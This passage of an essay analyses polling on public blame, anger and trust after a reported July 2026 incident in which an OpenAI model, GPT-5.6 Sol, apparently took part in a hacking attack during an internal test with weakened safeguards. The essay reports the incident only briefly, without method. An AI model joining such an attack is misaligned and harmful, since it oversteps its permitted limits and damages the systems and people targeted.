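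The format of the question partly explains this. YouGov's figures are very close to those from Fox News's poll after the Deepwater Horizon spill, in which people also had to pick one culprit. When Gallup let people rate each party separately that same month, far more blamed the regulators. Many Britons might also have given regulators a substantial share of the blame if YouGov had let them.

Someone can also decide that no regulator failed in its duty and still conclude that one should have a duty to prevent such incidents in future. Under the Path Model, people have little reason to blame officials who had no duty to prevent an accident, and in July 2026 few officials had a clear duty to supervise a company's internal tests. Kahn and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that most governments had resisted setting mandatory safeguards. A British respondent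 would have had even more trouble naming a regulator to blame, since the attack involved American companies.

According to Kahn and Forlini, OpenAI said it had delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, which later took part in the attack, at the American government's request. OpenAI made the model widely available on 9 July, days before the attack, after talks about its safeguards. A critic could blame officials for approving a dangerous model, but it would be hard to show that a stricter decision would have prevented the attack, because the talks concerned release to the public and OpenAI had weakened the safeguards for its own test.

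Some people may also want regulation because they are angry with AI companies. Making a company liable is a way to punish it, and most people have no other. Others may think governments were negligent in leaving the industry alone, and would say so if a pollster asked them separately. The YouGov figures fit all of these explanations. Pollsters could tell them apart by asking people how much they blame each party and why they support or oppose new rules.

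### Did anger rise, or trust fall, because of the attack?

The share of Americans who said they felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. OpenAI made its announcement in the middle of the later survey, which covered 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August.

That timing makes it possible to check whether the attack could explain the whole rise. Suppose that the interviews were spread evenly over the 28 days, and that anger had stayed at 19% until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. About 57% of people would then have answered before the announcement and 43% after it. For the average to reach 30%, anger among the later group would have had to jump to about 45%:

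(0.57 × 19) + (0.43 × 45) ≈ 30

One announcement is very unlikely to have more than doubled anger overnight. Much of the rise had probably happened earlier. The attack may have added to it, but the only way to show that is to compare answers from before and after 21 July, and early respondents may differ from late ones. The researchers also recruited people through an online company, not by random sampling, although they adjusted the results to match the population.

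Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was almost unchanged at 46%. But Republicans became more confident and Democrats less so, a reversal probably due more to politics than to any one incident.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell modestly, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. This year-to-year comparison can't isolate the effect of events in a single July.

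Fear about jobs is at least as plausible a cause of the lost trust. Trust in businesses fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Americans had also heard warnings about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, seen the government restrict two models in June, and argued about data centres. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot had harmed children or given dangerous advice, which would be another reason to distrust the company.

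The Optus breach is still a better guide than past AI failures to how a single incident can affect trust, because Biddle and colleagues happened to survey a national panel shortly before and after it. To learn as much from the next AI failure, researchers would need a similar panel already running, with separate questions about the company, its rivals and the government.
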